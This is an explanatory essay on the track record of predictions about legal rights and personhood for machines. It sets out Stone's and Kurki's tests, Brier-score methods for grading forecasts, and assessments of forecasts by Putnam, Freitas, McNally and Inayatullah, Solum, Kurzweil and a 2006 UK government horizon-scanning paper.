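# The track record of predictions about legal rights and personhood for machines

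## What legal personhood is and how predictions about it can be scored

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Every human being is a legal person from birth, and so are companies, universities and states, but machines so far are not. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that AI systems have no independent rights or duties under current US law, and that four states have passed statutes to keep them from becoming legal persons.

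Since the 1960s, philosophers, lawyers, futurists, parliaments and users of forecasting platforms have said when or how machines might gain legal rights or personhood. Some gave a date, while others argued for a new legal status, asked a government to look into one, or declared a robot a citizen. Such statements are hard to check against later events because "rights", "person" and "citizen" each have several meanings, so a statement can come true in one sense and fail in another.

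### A bundle of rights and duties

Lawyers have mostly defined a person as whoever holds any legal right or duty, and treated everything else as a thing. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and argues against it in *Legal Personhood* (2023). One of his difficult cases is slavery in the United States before the Civil War. Slaves were property and, for most purposes, non-persons, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions, so the Orthodox View would count them as persons.

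Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of many separable rights and duties, none of which is essential. The passive ones, which even an infant can have, include protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, freedom from ownership by others, and the ability to sue through a representative. The active ones require an agent and include making contracts unaided, answering for crimes, and paying for damage. A healthy adult has both kinds and a company has most of them, though exactly which ones varies. American companies, for instance, cannot plead the Fifth Amendment. A machine could in principle be given only the power to hold a bank account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) recommends tailoring the bundle in this way for AI agents, and gives "sanctionability without suffrage" as one possible package.

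The choice of definition can decide whether a prediction came true. Suppose a legislature banned cruelty to household robots and meant the ban to protect the robots themselves. The robots would then be legal persons under the Orthodox View, but under Kurki's view they would only have gained one weak right. Courts have run into the same problem with animals. In 2014 a New York court held that a person must have both rights and duties, and refused to recognize a chimpanzee as a person for that reason. Kurki points out that babies wouldn't meet this requirement either.

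Lawyers also divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are non-human persons that the law creates, such as companies, with a limited set of rights and duties. The law professor Simon Chesterman observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that almost all juridical persons are groups of humans. The exceptions include Indian temples and a New Zealand river. A machine that became a person by statute would most naturally be a juridical person, with whatever rights the legislature chose to list. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant machines this status now, but that none is required to and none should.

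### Moral status, consciousness and citizenship

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines something as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. This is separate from legal status. A company is a legal person, though few people think it matters for its own sake. Anyone who thinks a laboratory mouse's pain counts morally believes the mouse has moral status, even though it is not a legal person. Legislators may also protect something without believing it has moral status. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it would make people crueller to one another, and a law against kicking robots could have the same purpose.

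Whether something is conscious, meaning roughly whether it has any experience at all, is a further question. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river is conscious. Writers also use "sentience" in different senses. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest (2024) uses it for a mix of problem-solving intelligence and self-awareness in AI, whereas many writers mean the capacity to feel. The meaning of a prediction about "sentient AI" therefore depends a good deal on who is making it.

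Citizenship is membership of a state. Tourists can still sue and sign contracts in a country where they are not citizens. A government can call a robot a citizen without specifying which rights and duties the robot has.

### Stone's test for holding a right

A more practical test comes from environmental law. Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and other natural objects, and suggested in a footnote that the analysis might extend to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". A right, for Stone, requires at minimum some public authority that will review actions which conflict with it. To be a holder of rights, a thing must also meet three conditions:

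1. It has standing, which is the right to bring a case before a court. A lawyer or guardian may act for it, but the action is its own.
2. The court must take injury to the thing itself into account when it decides whether to grant relief.
3. The relief must go to the thing's benefit.

Stone illustrated this with two imaginary societies that allow slavery. In the first, a master can sue whoever beat his slave and collect the slave's lost market value. In the second, the slave can sue, the court bases the damages on the slave's pain and suffering, and the slave receives the money. Both societies discourage beatings to some degree, but the slave holds a right only in the second.

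A company easily passes this test because it can sue in its own name, courts count its losses separately from its shareholders', and any damages go into its own account. A company cannot speak, but lawyers speak for it, and Stone made this point in reply to the objection that rivers cannot speak.

If a visitor smashes a household robot, the owner sues, the court assesses what the owner lost, and the owner keeps the money, just as when a master sued over harm to a slave. In *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, a paper that grew out of futures research for Hawaii's courts, McNally and Inayatullah imagined a lawyer arguing that a family's robot is priceless because the family loves it. A sympathetic judge might raise the award, but the robot would still fail all three conditions, because the family would be bringing the claim, for its own loss, and keeping the money. The robot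 would meet the conditions if a guardian could sue in its name, the judge assessed the damage to the robot, and the payment went towards restoring it.

*Do Species Have Standing?* (Varner 1987) recounts that Stone later retreated to a weaker idea, which he called legal "considerateness". But the test does not depend on his original proposal, and it is still a good way to find out whether a supposed right has any practical effect.

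It does not account for duties. Maritime courts let claimants sue a ship, seize it and sell it to pay the judgment. In an 1844 case that Stone cites, the United States condemned and sold a ship that pirates had used without its owners' knowledge. The ship bore the liability but had no significant rights. Leibo and colleagues take ships as their model for AI agents with no identifiable owner. The test for this kind of status is whether a claimant can sue the machine and collect from assets it owns.

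### Two reasons for making a machine a person

Chesterman separates inherent reasons for giving machines legal personhood from instrumental ones, which concern its usefulness to humans. Making an autonomous system a legal person gives victims someone to blame when nobody can trace the fault to a programmer, maker or user, and lets the patent office grant the system a patent when it invents something valuable. Under the instrumental approach, legislators can choose the system's rights and duties to suit their policy, as they do for companies, without finding out what the machine really is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) counts this freedom among the approach's main advantages.

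The standard objection to holding a machine liable is that the victim may end up worse off. A carmaker could say that the self-driving car is the liable party, and the car owns nothing that could compensate the victim. This objection seems right for any product with a solvent manufacturer. It has less force when no manufacturer or owner is left to shift liability onto the machine. Leibo and colleagues worry about such a case, in which a program earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

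An inherent reason for making a machine a legal person rests on what the machine is owed. If it has moral status, the argument goes, the law should protect it whether or not that helps anybody else. Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) connects moral status to the bundle. It argues that an AI that mattered for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or someone in a coma, while any other AI could be a legal person only through its capacity to act.

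Different events would trigger the two reasons for granting personhood. A run of accidents that courts and insurers could not handle would push legislators towards granting it because it is useful. Evidence that machines are conscious, or a widespread belief that they are, would push legislators towards granting it to protect the machines. If someone predicts robot rights on grounds of consciousness and a liability statute then passes, the prediction has come true by luck, for a reason other than the one given.

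### Five kinds of statement

People who write about machine personhood do at least five different things, and it is easy to treat all of them as forecasts.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | McNally and Inayatullah: a "strong possibility" that robots will have rights within 25 to 50 years | Wait for the date, then mark it right or wrong; use a Brier score if there is a probability |
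| Conditional forecast | Chesterman: if one state gives AI systems personality, other states would probably recognise it | Score it only if the condition comes about; otherwise it is void |
| Proposal | Stone: give legal rights to forests and rivers | Record whether a body with the power to adopt it did so, wholly or in part |
| Request to study | European Parliament, 2017: the Commission should consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots | Check whether the Commission studied the idea and what it answered |
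| Publicity act | Saudi Arabia, 2017: citizenship for the robot Sophia | Look for a legal effect, such as a right that a court would enforce |

Conditional forecasts are the safest to make. For example, "Once robots are conscious, they will have rights" cannot be proved wrong while people still disagree about whether any robot is conscious. Scoring such a forecast therefore requires a separate test of whether its condition has been met.

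Proposals tend to be justified partly by forecasts, such as that existing liability law will be inadequate, and those forecasts can be scored. A legislature's rejection of a proposal does not show that its author predicted wrongly, since the author may have expected the rejection.

Whether something is a request or a stunt can also be a matter of judgement. Chesterman classes both the European Parliament's resolution and Sophia's citizenship as publicity stunts. This seems too harsh on the Parliament, which put a question to an institution that could answer it, and that answer can be scored.

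### Probabilities and resolution criteria

When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form, for one yes-or-no question, it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several questions one takes the average. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

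In an invented example, Anna and Ben predict in 2020 whether their country's parliament will let robots own property by the end of 2025. Anna gives it a 70% chance and Ben gives it 10%. No such law passes, so Anna scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and Ben scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, where lower is better. If the law had passed, Anna would have scored 0.09 and Ben 0.81. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

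One question shows very little about Anna's or Ben's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. Rare events are also hard to score, because anyone who answers 1% to every question about machine personhood will score very well for as long as nothing happens, even with no insight. It is fairer to compare forecasts with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable cases.

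Scoring a forecast requires a value for o, and assigning one requires a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the forecast came true. In *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, deal with edge cases in advance and state the dates. It also recommends a check that it credits to Philip Tetlock, asking whether a genuine clairvoyant who looked at the future could say definitely if the event had happened. "Robots will have rights" fails this check because the clairvoyant would have to ask which robots, which rights and which country are meant, and whether the robot Sophia counts.

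A version much closer to scorable might read: "Before 1 January 2040, a national legislature will enact a statute under which an AI system can own property and sue in its own name." Even this needs qualifications. A company run by an AI system should presumably not count, because the company is the legal person. As worded, a court ruling to the same effect would not count either, which many readers would find absurd.

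Mismatches like this have cost people money. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on debt forgiveness whose rules required a law or an executive order. The government granted the relief by another route, and traders who had correctly predicted it lost. To catch such mismatches, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline is broader or narrower than the criteria. The risk is especially high for legal personhood because it could be granted through a statute, a judgment or an official register.

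Most older predictions did not define what would count as coming true, so whoever scores them now has to choose a criterion, and choosing it afterwards can make almost any author look right or wrong. The fairest criterion is the author's own definition, where there is one. McNally and Inayatullah set out Stone's three conditions when they explain what having legal rights means, so their forecast can be tested, but they give no probability. A "strong possibility" might mean 40% or 80%, which would give a Brier score of 0.16 or 0.64 if the prediction turned out wrong.

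## Predictions from 1964 to 1992

The first academics to write about rights for machines were mostly not trying to forecast anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, raised the subject because he hoped it would clarify how we talk about human minds, and he gave no date or probability. Fiction writers had raised it earlier. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, cites Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League campaigns on behalf of robot slaves, and the philosopher Michael Scriven, who in 1960 imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots. Scriven also proposed teaching robots English, teaching them not to lie, and counting the first one that said it was a person as a person.

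### Putnam's robot Oscar

Putnam asked the audience at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association whether a robot, Oscar, would be conscious if it were "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological theory fits both. Oscar has internal states that play the roles of belief, preference and pain. These states relate to one another, to what Oscar senses and to what Oscar does in the same way ours do. Oscar's hardware can be anything.

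Putnam answered the usual arguments that robots could not be conscious. One was that a robot merely plays back its programmer's wit, as a phonograph record plays music. He replied that a robot that learns could make a joke its programmer never thought of. Another was that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it. He replied that a sufficiently advanced surgeon could do the same to a person. He also noticed that these arguments depend on robots being artifacts whose behaviour somebody planned. By that reasoning, if we discovered that superior beings had made us and planned our behaviour, we would have to conclude that we had never been conscious.

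Putnam found the arguments that Oscar is conscious no better. He imagined that Oscar's kind build robots of their own and wonder whether those are conscious. They know everything about how the new machines work and behave, and Putnam saw no further fact for them to find. He thought humans are in the same position with Oscar. He concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and that the decision is whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we had to decide, he would prefer to count them as conscious, because discrimination by the hardness of body parts seemed to him as silly as discrimination by skin colour. But he added that his purpose was to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them.

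Putnam's forecast takes up only a few lines. He wrote that this problem might become one of the "civil rights of robots", and "much faster than any of us now expect". He thought it entirely possible that robots would one day exist and argue that they were alive and conscious. If they did, he expected philosophical prejudices to harden into conservative political attitudes. He did not say that any legislature would grant robots rights, or which rights they might get. A commentator at the same symposium still found him "too ready to give robots the vote".

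The prediction he did make has held up fairly well. Legal status for robots became a political question when the European Parliament took it up in 2017, and four US states have legislated against it. Nobody can score his claim that this would happen "much faster than any of us now expect", because nobody recorded what his audience expected, but the 53 years it took is not fast by most standards.

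### Stone's "unthinkable"

In his 1972 article on rights for trees, Christopher Stone wrote that each extension of legal rights to a new kind of holder had been "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. Later writers found this historical claim very useful. Stone argued that things lack rights because of a legal convention, which people mistake for a decree of nature. He wanted to stop readers from dismissing rights for forests out of hand, and the point is a good one for that purpose.

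McNally and Inayatullah conceded that robots with rights were unthinkable at present, quoted Stone, and ended by calling robot rights "an eventuality". A decade later, in *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) wrote that robots would have legal rights one day ("they will, to be sure!") and quoted the same passage from Stone. He was more confident than in the first paper but no longer gave dates. He also reported that colleagues had ridiculed the first paper more than anything else he had written. Some in Pakistan asked why he worried about robots when people there lacked human rights, and the futurist Hazel Henderson was willing to join an internet discussion list as long as nobody on it discussed the rights of robots. Inayatullah wondered whether the ridicule was a good sign, since another futurist, James Dator, held that useful statements about the future should sound ridiculous.

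Stone considered only extensions of rights that succeeded. If, hypothetically, reformers had made 100 unthinkable proposals and five had become law, all five successes would once have been unthinkable, as Stone says, but the next unthinkable proposal would still have only about a 5% chance. A forecast based on Stone's remark needs to count the failures too, which neither McNally nor Inayatullah did. Testing whether rights expand step by step would require studying the history of rivers, animals and companies. Because "one day" sets no deadline, the prediction can come true but can never be proved wrong.

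### Lehman-Wilzig's ladder

Sam Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, had a more specific reason for expecting machines to rise in law. He was mainly interested in the harm that robots might do, including crimes by "humanoids", and he looked for existing legal categories that courts could apply to them. In the order in which McNally and Inayatullah give them, they are:

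1. Product liability. The robot is a complicated machine, and those who made, imported, sold, repaired or certified it may have to pay for the harm it does.
2. Dangerous animals. The robot moves about and gives an impression of intelligence, so its owner has to keep it under control.
3. Slavery. The robot is property, but property that can understand what it is doing.
4. Diminished capacity. The robot is legally independent, with a reduced ability to start actions or to grasp their consequences.
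5. Children. McNally and Inayatullah liked this one, since they expected robots to be "high in brain power and low in wisdom".
6. Agency. The robot acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under that person's orders.

Lehman-Wilzig thought the most important legal step was from treating robots as products to treating them as animals, though he granted that it makes a fairly small difference to who pays. In his view, a court that applied the law of dangerous animals to a robot would be conceding that the robot has consciousness and perhaps some semblance of free will, and after that, he wrote, "further jurisprudential evolution becomes inevitable".

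As of December 2026, the law is still on the first step and treats AI systems as things that people make, sell and use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has suggested treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals and harmless ones like pets, but this is not the law. The condition of Lehman-Wilzig's forecast has therefore not been met, and the forecast is void for now.

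There is also good reason to doubt it, given how the law has treated animals. In the institute's example, a farmer whose pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens has to pay for them, even if the wolf had always been tame. If a Chihuahua kills them, its owner generally has to pay only if he knew that particular dog was dangerous. Courts that apply such rules accept that wolves and dogs are conscious, but have not given either the legal position of a child or an agent. A court could apply the wolf rule to delivery robots simply because it assigns the cost sensibly, without taking a position on whether robots have minds.

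A court could skip part of Lehman-Wilzig's sequence and move from treating a machine as a product to treating it as an agent, without first treating it as an animal. Lehman-Wilzig himself pointed out that an agent needs no legal capacity under the common law, so a slave, an infant or an insane person could act for a principal. Something close to this was already happening in shops. In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, the California lawyer Robert Freitas (1985) described supermarket computers that detected low stock and ordered more from a separately owned warehouse without human involvement. He called the result a simple contract between computers. It was more accurately a contract between the two companies, and neither needed to regard its computer as having even the status of an animal.

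In 1981 Lehman-Wilzig had placed the point of no return where the law began to treat machines as animals. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) moved it to where a machine acquired volition, the ability to choose how to behave. He argued that ancient law credited animals with consciousness but not with volition, so lawyers would have to move such a machine out of the animal category and into a higher one. The later version fits the history of animals much better, since it allows a machine to remain a legal animal indefinitely. It is also harder to score, because people who disagree about free will are going to disagree about which machines have volition.

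### Home robots, marriage and authorship

Freitas was at least half joking in his article for the magazine *Student Lawyer*, but he gave dates. He predicted that robots able to climb stairs, wash dishes and take spoken orders in plain English would be widely available by 2005. He also predicted that by 2010 most new homes would offer a cheap domestic robot as an option, controlled by a computer in the house. Both forecasts were wrong, and most of the robots that households bought in those years were vacuum cleaners.

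Freitas's legal puzzles about these machines have held up better than his dates. If one household robot sees a crime and its software then moves to another robot, he asked, is the second robot's testimony hearsay? He thought that rights should belong to the software rather than the body, then showed how awkward this would be. If a court convicts a program of a felony, are all the existing copies guilty too? If someone shoots a robot and its owner restores it from a backup, has there been a murder? Similar questions arise for software without a robot body, and anyone who drafts a legal status for AI agents today has to specify which copy of the software holds it.

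Freitas was too quick to see progress in the courts, though. In *Wells v. United States* (1981), a court inferred that a pilot had been negligent from evidence that he switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. Freitas counted this as "pro-robot precedent", arguing that the judges had ranked a machine's judgement above a human's. But the duty in that case fell on the pilot, and the autopilot meets none of Stone's three conditions for holding a right.

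Freitas also reported a forecast by Arthur Harkins, a sociologist and futurist at the University of Minnesota. Harkins expected that within twenty years, by 2005, robots with simulated skin and sexual functions would create "the potential for marriage between living and nonliving beings", in many cases with traditional vows and a country club reception. As a forecast that the law would recognise such a marriage, this was wrong in 2005 and is still wrong in 2026, and lawmakers in some US states have since drafted bans. The forecast could hardly fail, however, if "potential" means only that somebody might want such a marriage.

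The article's best prediction was that courts would soon have to grapple with an unstated assumption in copyright law, that authors must be human. American courts did rule on the question, but only in the 2020s, when they kept the assumption. Freitas did not predict how they would rule. A national commission on new uses of copyrighted works had already concluded in 1978 that the author of a computer-generated work is the person who uses the program. Someone who knew of that report could reasonably have guessed that judges would also start by assuming that authors are human.

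Freitas is partly responsible for Putnam's reputation as an advocate of robot rights. Freitas's online version of the article quotes Putnam's line about the hardness of body parts but omits the surrounding words, in which Putnam says he would prefer to extend our concept of consciousness. It also omits Putnam's remark that improving our concepts was not his aim. Few scholars pursued the question of machine rights in the meantime. Harris reviewed the works that cite Putnam's paper and found that most of those that mention rights for machines do so only briefly.

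### The forecast from the Hawaii courts

One forecast of legal change from this period has a deadline that has not yet passed. Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah were planners for the Hawaii judiciary, whose futures programme forecast caseloads, studied proposed laws and looked for issues that officials had not yet noticed. They wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of robot rights within 25 to 50 years. Harris dates their paper to 1988, which puts that period between 2013 and 2038.

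Some of the paper's technical expectations failed early. The paper reported that engineers expected computers made from living bacteria to arrive in the early 1990s, and it said these would force people to redefine life. No such computer came into general use. The legal argument does not depend on such computers, however, because it rests mostly on a theory of how any group comes to have rights.

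McNally and Inayatullah took their theory of how groups gain rights from Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, who had drawn it from studies of children's rights, women's rights and the rights of disabled people, among others. First, people come to see the group's members as rational. Next, thinkers supply an ideology that justifies this view. The institutions that control the group then begin to change how they exercise authority, and networks form that connect its members with lawyers and intermediaries. Lawyers take on the first cases, representation becomes routine, and finally the government itself acts for the group. McNally and Inayatullah expected the first stage to be the hardest for robots, at least in the West, where people regard only autonomous adult humans as rational.

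That first stage now looks like one of the easier ones, since plenty of people will say that a chatbot reasons. There has also been progress on the second. Harris describes a fast-growing academic literature on the moral consideration of artificial entities, with nearly 300 works in one earlier review. Harris also works for the Sentience Institute, a research group that would fit among Milner's networks. But none of the stages from legal representation onwards has happened. A lawyer can't represent a client that has no standing, and the theory is least helpful here, because it predicts that representation comes next without explaining what would make a court allow it.

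McNally and Inayatullah thought robots would gain rights only in so far as this strengthened the capitalist system, and most likely during a "system crisis", when anarchy and legal unpredictability threatened it. AI and robotics might themselves cause the crisis. Legislators would then grant rights out of necessity, whereas in Milner's stages rights come from persuasion and organising. If the crisis view is correct, growing academic interest is a poor guide to timing, and a forecaster would do better to watch for insurers and courts that can no longer cope. No such breakdown has happened yet, so the idea is untested.

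"The Rights of Robots" (1988) predicted that until robots had rights, courts would treat them most like slaves, which people could use and abuse and which could not sue. This was correct as of 2026, though "property" describes robots' legal position just as well.

The main forecast runs until the end of 2038, but the years without robot rights count against it. Suppose that "strong possibility" meant a 60% chance, spread evenly over the 25 years from 2013 to 2038, with a 40% chance of no rights by then. About 14 of those years have passed. The remaining 11 account for 60 × 11/25, or about 26 percentage points. Someone who held the original view and has learned nothing else since 1988 should therefore now put the chance at 26/(26 + 40), or roughly 40%, about a third lower. The even spread favors the critics, since McNally and Inayatullah might have said that the later years were likelier.

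### Solum's trustee and Solum's plaintiff

The law professor Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, was more cautious about dates. He thought no existing program justified serious inquiry by a judge, and he only cited other people's estimates of when human-level machines would arrive. One was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, meaning that people questioning it in writing could not reliably tell it from a human. Solum's own claims are conditional. He imagined two legal cases and asked what should happen, and what probably would, if machines became capable enough to raise them.

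In the first case an AI becomes a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. Solum imagined this happening in three stages. At first a program helps a human trustee by placing investment orders, paying the beneficiaries and filing the tax return. Later it invests better than humans do, and people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice. One human can then look after thousands of trusts and do little except sign documents. Finally somebody names the program itself as trustee to save the human's fee.

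One objection is that an AI could not answer for its mistakes. Solum replied that it could buy insurance against negligence, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. It could not go to prison for theft, but if its design made it incapable of stealing, there would be no theft to deter. He admitted that this reply is less convincing to people who think the purpose of punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

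The other objection is that an AI may lack the judgement a trustee needs. If a trust's terms required investment in Imperial Russian bonds and a revolutionary government then repudiated them, a simple program might keep buying because the price had fallen. A trustee also has to be fair between beneficiaries and know when to settle a lawsuit. Solum could find no legal category of trustee limited to simple trusts, so he concluded that an AI would need all these abilities before the law let it serve, although he saw advantages in creating such a category. He did not think it would matter whether the AI had an inner life.

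Software now does much of the work in Solum's first stage. The last stage has not arrived, and under present law it can't, because a trustee must hold title to the trust's property and an AI system cannot own anything. Solum wrote that the ability to cope with complex novelty was not on the immediate horizon, but a language model in 2026 can easily explain why a trustee should stop buying the bonds of a fallen government. His condition is therefore much closer to being met than in 1992, but the legal consequence is hardly any closer. The forecast remains open, though this is some evidence that competence alone does not change the law.

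In Solum's second, more ambitious case, an AI claims that nobody may own it because the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery, and a lawyer sues its owner on its behalf. Solum considered the objection that only humans can have such rights. He did not rely on the fact that companies have some constitutional rights, since a company's rights may be only a stand-in for those of its shareholders. He answered the objection that whoever makes an AI should own it by noting that parents make children but do not own them.

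Solum spent most of his effort examining the claim that an AI would lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. He ruled out souls as a basis for legal decisions in a society that disagrees about religion. For consciousness, he imagined a trial in which the owner's lawyer argues that the machine only acts as if it were aware, and the AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly check whether a neighbour is aware either. Solum thought the jury could decide either way, and expected the verdict to depend a good deal on the jurors' own experiences with AI.

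This led Solum to one explicit forecast, which he introduced with "My prediction (and it is only that)". It concerned intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Solum predicted that this lack of understanding would not make much difference if people came to find it useful in daily life to treat AIs as having beliefs and intentions. However, if scientists had a well-confirmed theory of consciousness showing that a machine produced only the outward symptoms, he thought that would probably settle the matter against the machine.

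The condition of this prediction has largely been met, since people now routinely say that an AI system knows, thinks or wants something. The legal half remains untested. Solum assumed that judges and juries would face the question first, after long everyday experience with AI, but state legislators took it up before them. A lawyer could still bring Solum's case, because a state statute cannot override the federal Constitution, but elected bodies would already have taken a position against it. Putnam came closer on this point, since he expected the opposition to become political.

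## Dated forecasts from 1999 to 2017

Solum had cited Ray Kurzweil only for the date when a machine might pass the Turing test. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil also dated the legal consequences. The book's chapters on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 describe each year in the present tense, and between them Kurzweil talks with Molly, an imaginary woman who lives through all these years. He forecasts both what machines will be able to do and how people and the law will treat them, and so far the legal forecasts have been more accurate.

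### Kurzweil's 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil made two legal forecasts for 2019. He predicted that the law would still require "a human agent of responsibility" for a transaction, even if a machine had initiated all of it. This was right in 2019 and still is in 2026. He also predicted that people would seriously discuss whether computers have experiences, but that machine rights would not yet have "entered mainstream debate". They probably entered it sooner than he predicted. In 2017 the European Parliament asked about electronic persons and Saudi Arabia announced a robot's citizenship, though one could call both curiosities.

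His technical forecasts for the same year mostly erred in the other direction. He expected reliable robots to do the cleaning and other household chores everywhere, and automated driving systems to be on nearly all roads. Neither existed in 2019. He also expected people to begin relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers. That forecast was early but has since become a fair description.

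For 2029, Kurzweil forecast that machines would pass versions of the Turing test that competent judges accept, with some controversy remaining. He also predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and to have emotional and spiritual experiences as wide as ours, "and these claims are largely accepted". Whether the claims are accepted depends on what people believe, so engineering advances alone cannot make that part of the forecast true.

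Kurzweil's legal forecast for 2029 is much more modest. In it, discussion of machines' legal rights "is growing", but the law does not yet fully recognise them, and machines are protected mostly by their influence over decisions of every kind. Kurzweil therefore expected most people to accept that machines are conscious before the law fully recognised their rights.

In Molly's conversation, her virtual assistant, George, has made an invention, but she holds the patent because George has no standing and "needed a responsible agent". Machine magistrates decide most cases in some courts, although officially they are only agents of a human judge. A census commission can't agree on which machines to count as persons, because machines can merge or split into several personalities. Groups opposed to the technology press the commission to keep a conservative definition. Scoring a comic dialogue line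 by line would be unfair, but the patent problem reached real courts well before 2029.

By 2099, in Kurzweil's account, "the basic rights of machine-based intelligence have been settled". He doesn't list these rights or say when between 2029 and 2099 they were settled. The conversation mentions rules requiring minds that run as software to keep at least three recent backup copies, a movement that demands the right to delete all of them, and legislation protecting humans who have stayed mostly biological. Machines clearly hold the stronger position by this point in the story, but a forecaster would need much more detail to write a resolution criterion.

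Kurzweil explained in a short essay for *Time* why he expected machines to win rights. His website's press pages reprinted it as *Question Everything — Will robots need rights?* (2015). He argued that our whole moral system is based on consciousness but science cannot test for it, so whether machines get rights depends on whether they convince us that they are conscious. He predicted, in the words of the reprint's title, that "Robots will demand rights and we'll grant them".

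The growing discussion that Kurzweil forecast for 2029 has arrived early. In March 2026, for example, Matthew Holman argued in *The Rights of Sentient Machines* that a schema of fundamental rights should be ready before the first conscious AI system exists. But the link Kurzweil drew between conviction and rights is weaker than his essay suggests, because it takes too little account of the people who are not convinced. He imagined them lobbying a census commission, but not legislatures ruling out machine persons in advance, as four US states have done.

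### The British government's 700 words

In December 2006 the Horizon Scanning Centre, part of the British government's Office of Science and Innovation, published a paper called *Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?* Staff at Outsights, a management consultancy, and Ipsos MORI, a polling company, wrote it. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, had sponsored about 270 such papers on issues that might surprise the government over the next 50 years.

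The roboticist Alan Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, described the paper as a little over 700 words long. Its authors gave the development one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of "21-50+ years", which means from about 2027 to 2056 or later. Their argument had three steps:

1. Engineers achieve artificial intelligence and it comes into wide use, or robots become able to reproduce and improve themselves.
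2. In that case, "calls may be made for human rights to be extended to robots".
3. If states then grant full rights, they will owe robots income support, housing and "possibly robo-healthcare". Robots in turn might vote, pay taxes and even do compulsory military service.

According to Winfield, the single star applied to the second step, the calls for rights. He wondered whether it meant a 33% chance. He also pointed out that it was unclear whether humans or robots would call for these rights. The only link provided was to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, which suggested humans.

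The chance of calls for robot rights can be much higher than the chance of robots getting those rights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one star meant a one-in-three chance of calls, and that such calls had a one-in-four chance of success. The chance of robots getting rights would be about 8%.

Newspapers presented robot rights as almost certain. In the Financial Times, Salamander Davoudi's *UK report says robots will have rights* (2006) opened with a keyboard suing its owner for assault and vacuum cleaners voting, and only then explained that this was an idea about what "we may one day" do. InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* said that the authors expected this in about 50 years, then quoted their sentence with "may" in it. The trade site techpartner.news added that fully sentient robots would be commonplace by 2056. On American public radio, Stephen Beard reported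 in *Robots have rights too!* that the authors were "at pains to point out" that they were not making a prediction, but few people would have guessed this from the headline alone. Neither InformationWeek nor The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* mentioned the one-star rating. Journalists later treated the European Parliament's resolution in much the same way.

The paper is partly to blame. It hedged the likely part of its argument, that somebody might call for robot rights, but said confidently that states "will be obligated" to provide benefits, which was far less likely. Anyone looking for a quotation would naturally choose robo-healthcare. At 700 words, the paper also had little room to explain why a state that gave robots rights would have to house them, when companies have many legal rights but no right to council housing.

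The paper was also thinly researched. Owen Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, complained to The Times, in *Human rights for robots?* (2007), that it had only five references. Three were more than 20 years old, and only one was to work by an active scientist in the field. This is a fair criticism of the paper as a forecast. It is less damaging to the paper as a horizon scan, which lists possible surprises and would not have been wrong if nobody had ever called for robot rights, since most such surprises never happen.

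People have already called for them, and 2027, the first date in the forecast range, has not arrived yet. Whether the condition has been met depends on what "artificial intelligence" means in the forecast. If systems like today's language models count, the first and second steps have happened sooner than forecast, but the third has not happened.

### Winfield's counter-forecast

Winfield, who headed the Bristol Robotics Lab, was one of the paper's first critics. In *Rights for robots?* (2007), a report of a talk he gave that February, he called the idea "absurd" on the proposed timescale, though not in principle. He said robot rights would not come in his lifetime, but "just possibly in the lifetime of our youngsters". In an article he wrote two weeks later, he put the likelihood of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years at "so small as to be negligible".

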